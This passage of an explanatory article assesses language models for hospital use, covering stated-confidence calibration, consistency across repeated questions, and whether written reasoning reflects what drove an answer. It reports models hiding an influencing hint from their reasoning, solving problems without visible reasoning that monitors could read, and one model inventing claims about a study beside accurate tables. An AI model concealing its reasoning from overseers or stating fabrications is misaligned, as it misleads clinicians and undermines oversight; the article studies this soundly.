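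The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the stated confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question. Its actual score was lower, so its varying confidence did add information.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The models saw either just the relevant files or the whole collection. The table covers answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more:

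| Model and files | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant files | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole collection | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant files | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, whole collection | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol put every answer in this top band, so its confidence did not help identify the 17% that were wrong. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gaps may be smaller.

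Other tests from October 2026 also found overconfidence:

- On difficult questions with images, all eight models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and the worst model by 59.6.
- In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained made-up claims. It gave 88% of its judgements a confidence of 0.9 or higher, and 69% of its errors were among them.
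- In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a much narrower test of guessing an author's age, stated confidence gave no useful sign of correctness for five of six models.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's stated confidence more accurate. GPT-5's Brier score in *ConfidenceBench* improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude's confidence on logic questions was substantially less calibrated after it solved them than before.

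One likely reason for the overconfidence is how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent model releases and found no calibration results.

A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* suggests sorting answers by stated confidence and checking a sample from each group. If 800 of 1,000 answers have a stated confidence of 90% or more, staff could check 50 of those and 50 of the other 200. If 41 and 25 are right, the estimated accuracy is 82% in the first group, 50% in the second and about 76% overall. With 50 answers checked, the first group's true accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 90%.

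The ward's 40%, by contrast, is a forecast about a patient, so the hospital can check it against outcomes like any other risk score. While it collects those outcomes, the hospital has to keep the model version, the wording of the question and the number of repeated answers fixed, because changing any of them can change the forecast. If the forecasts prove calibrated, they deserve the same weight as calibrated scores from the old model.

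### When a nurse has seen only good answers

Operators usually judge a language model by the answers they have seen. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) show how misleading this can be. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

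The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The average for those five models was 86%. The table shows three of the 18:

| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Four variants, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
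| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two figures are almost equal, so it tended to miss the same questions every time, and asking it again would rarely have exposed the error. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right in six tries, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

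If a model is wrong 3% of the time, a nurse who reads 30 of its answers has a 40% chance of seeing only correct ones. Thirty correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

Good answers about similar patients are also less reassuring than they seem. Among the 12 best models, in most families of four questions with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A language model might likewise read three patients' charts correctly and misread a similar fourth.

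A second model may not catch the mistake either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Sánchez also found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, although how strong this tendency was depended on the grader.

The wrong answers may not look surprising, since 40% of them were off by one or had a single wrong element. A breathing rate of 22 misread as 21, for example, would not alarm anyone. Most wrong answers also came without a warning. Those from Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, as classified by a language model.

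The exam overstates how often these models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. On the main question of each family, 91% of people's individual answers were correct. Of the models' wrong answers, 73% involved misreading an image, so a hospital that supplies typed values might see fewer errors than one that supplies photographs of monitors.

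### Why the reasons are not a record

A language model writes both its stated confidence and its reasons one token at a time. Reasons written after the confidence cannot have produced it, but reasons written first can influence it, and working through a problem in writing often improves the answer. Even then, much of the computation happens inside the network between tokens and never appears as text.

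In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving a supposed answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These rates may differ for current models.

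A model's written steps can also reach the right result before the model gives a different final answer. Kelly and colleagues found this in 42 of the 132 failures they examined, in which models made mistakes while carrying out a simple procedure on text. Most of the 132 failures came from small models. A nurse who checked only the steps in these cases would have approved a wrong answer.

Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as described by the UK's AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the Chinese news site Phoenix in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to better initial training on text, so the ability will probably keep growing.

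The ward could run its own hint test. Developers would add a colleague's note reading "probably sepsis" to copies of old records, then ask the model for the risk several times with the note and several times without it. If the note raises the average estimate from 20% to 40% but the model's reasons mention only lactate and breathing, the explanation has left out the cause of the increase. Developers can also check a finding that the reasons do mention, such as lactate, by removing it from the record and asking again, as they would to test an attribution.

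A nurse at the bedside can check whether each stated fact is true. Sánchez recommends tying every claim to a specific document that the reader can open. He describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables from his results alongside invented claims about how his study worked. When he challenged it, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." That is a single case, but it shows why readers shouldn't trust the surrounding sentences just because the figures are correct. On the ward, "lactate 3.2" can link to the laboratory result. The link would prove that the value is real, but not that it produced the 40%.

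### When a language model explains another model

A hospital could keep its old sepsis model and use a language model only to turn that model's attributions into readable prose. The risk estimate would then still come from a tested model. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such narratives help, using a model that forecast one household's weekly electricity use.

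GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives from the forecasts and their SHAP values. The same two models, not people, then judged the forecasts with and without the narratives, making 2,730 judgements in all. Both models had the inputs and SHAP values each time, so the comparison measured the effect of adding the narratives.

| Task | Right without narrative | Right with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
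| Predict how the forecast would respond to a changed input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate errors after studying five earlier examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant, but the fall in the last row was. In another experiment, some judges received a narrative about a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those with the correct narrative and 45.0% for those with none. Both kinds of narrative slightly raised the judges' stated confidence, so the presence of text may have mattered more than its content.

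To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The forecasting model computed a forecast and SHAP values from the false data, and the language models described both as if nothing were wrong. Their explanations were faithful to the forecasting model but made the false data sound reasonable.

The narratives also reduced false alarms, in which judges rejected sound forecasts, from 5% to 1.7%. The narratives may therefore have made judges more willing to accept any forecast without making them worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. That would still be a problem on a ward that sets its alert threshold low to avoid missing cases.

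These judge models are much older than today's best models, and people might react differently from them. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger in people, and the medical students who followed fluent but wrong advice are some evidence for that. Until someone tests it with nurses, a hospital that wants narratives should use separate software to check for faulty or unfamiliar inputs, and display that software's warning above the narrative. If the language model also writes the warning, it may explain the problem away.
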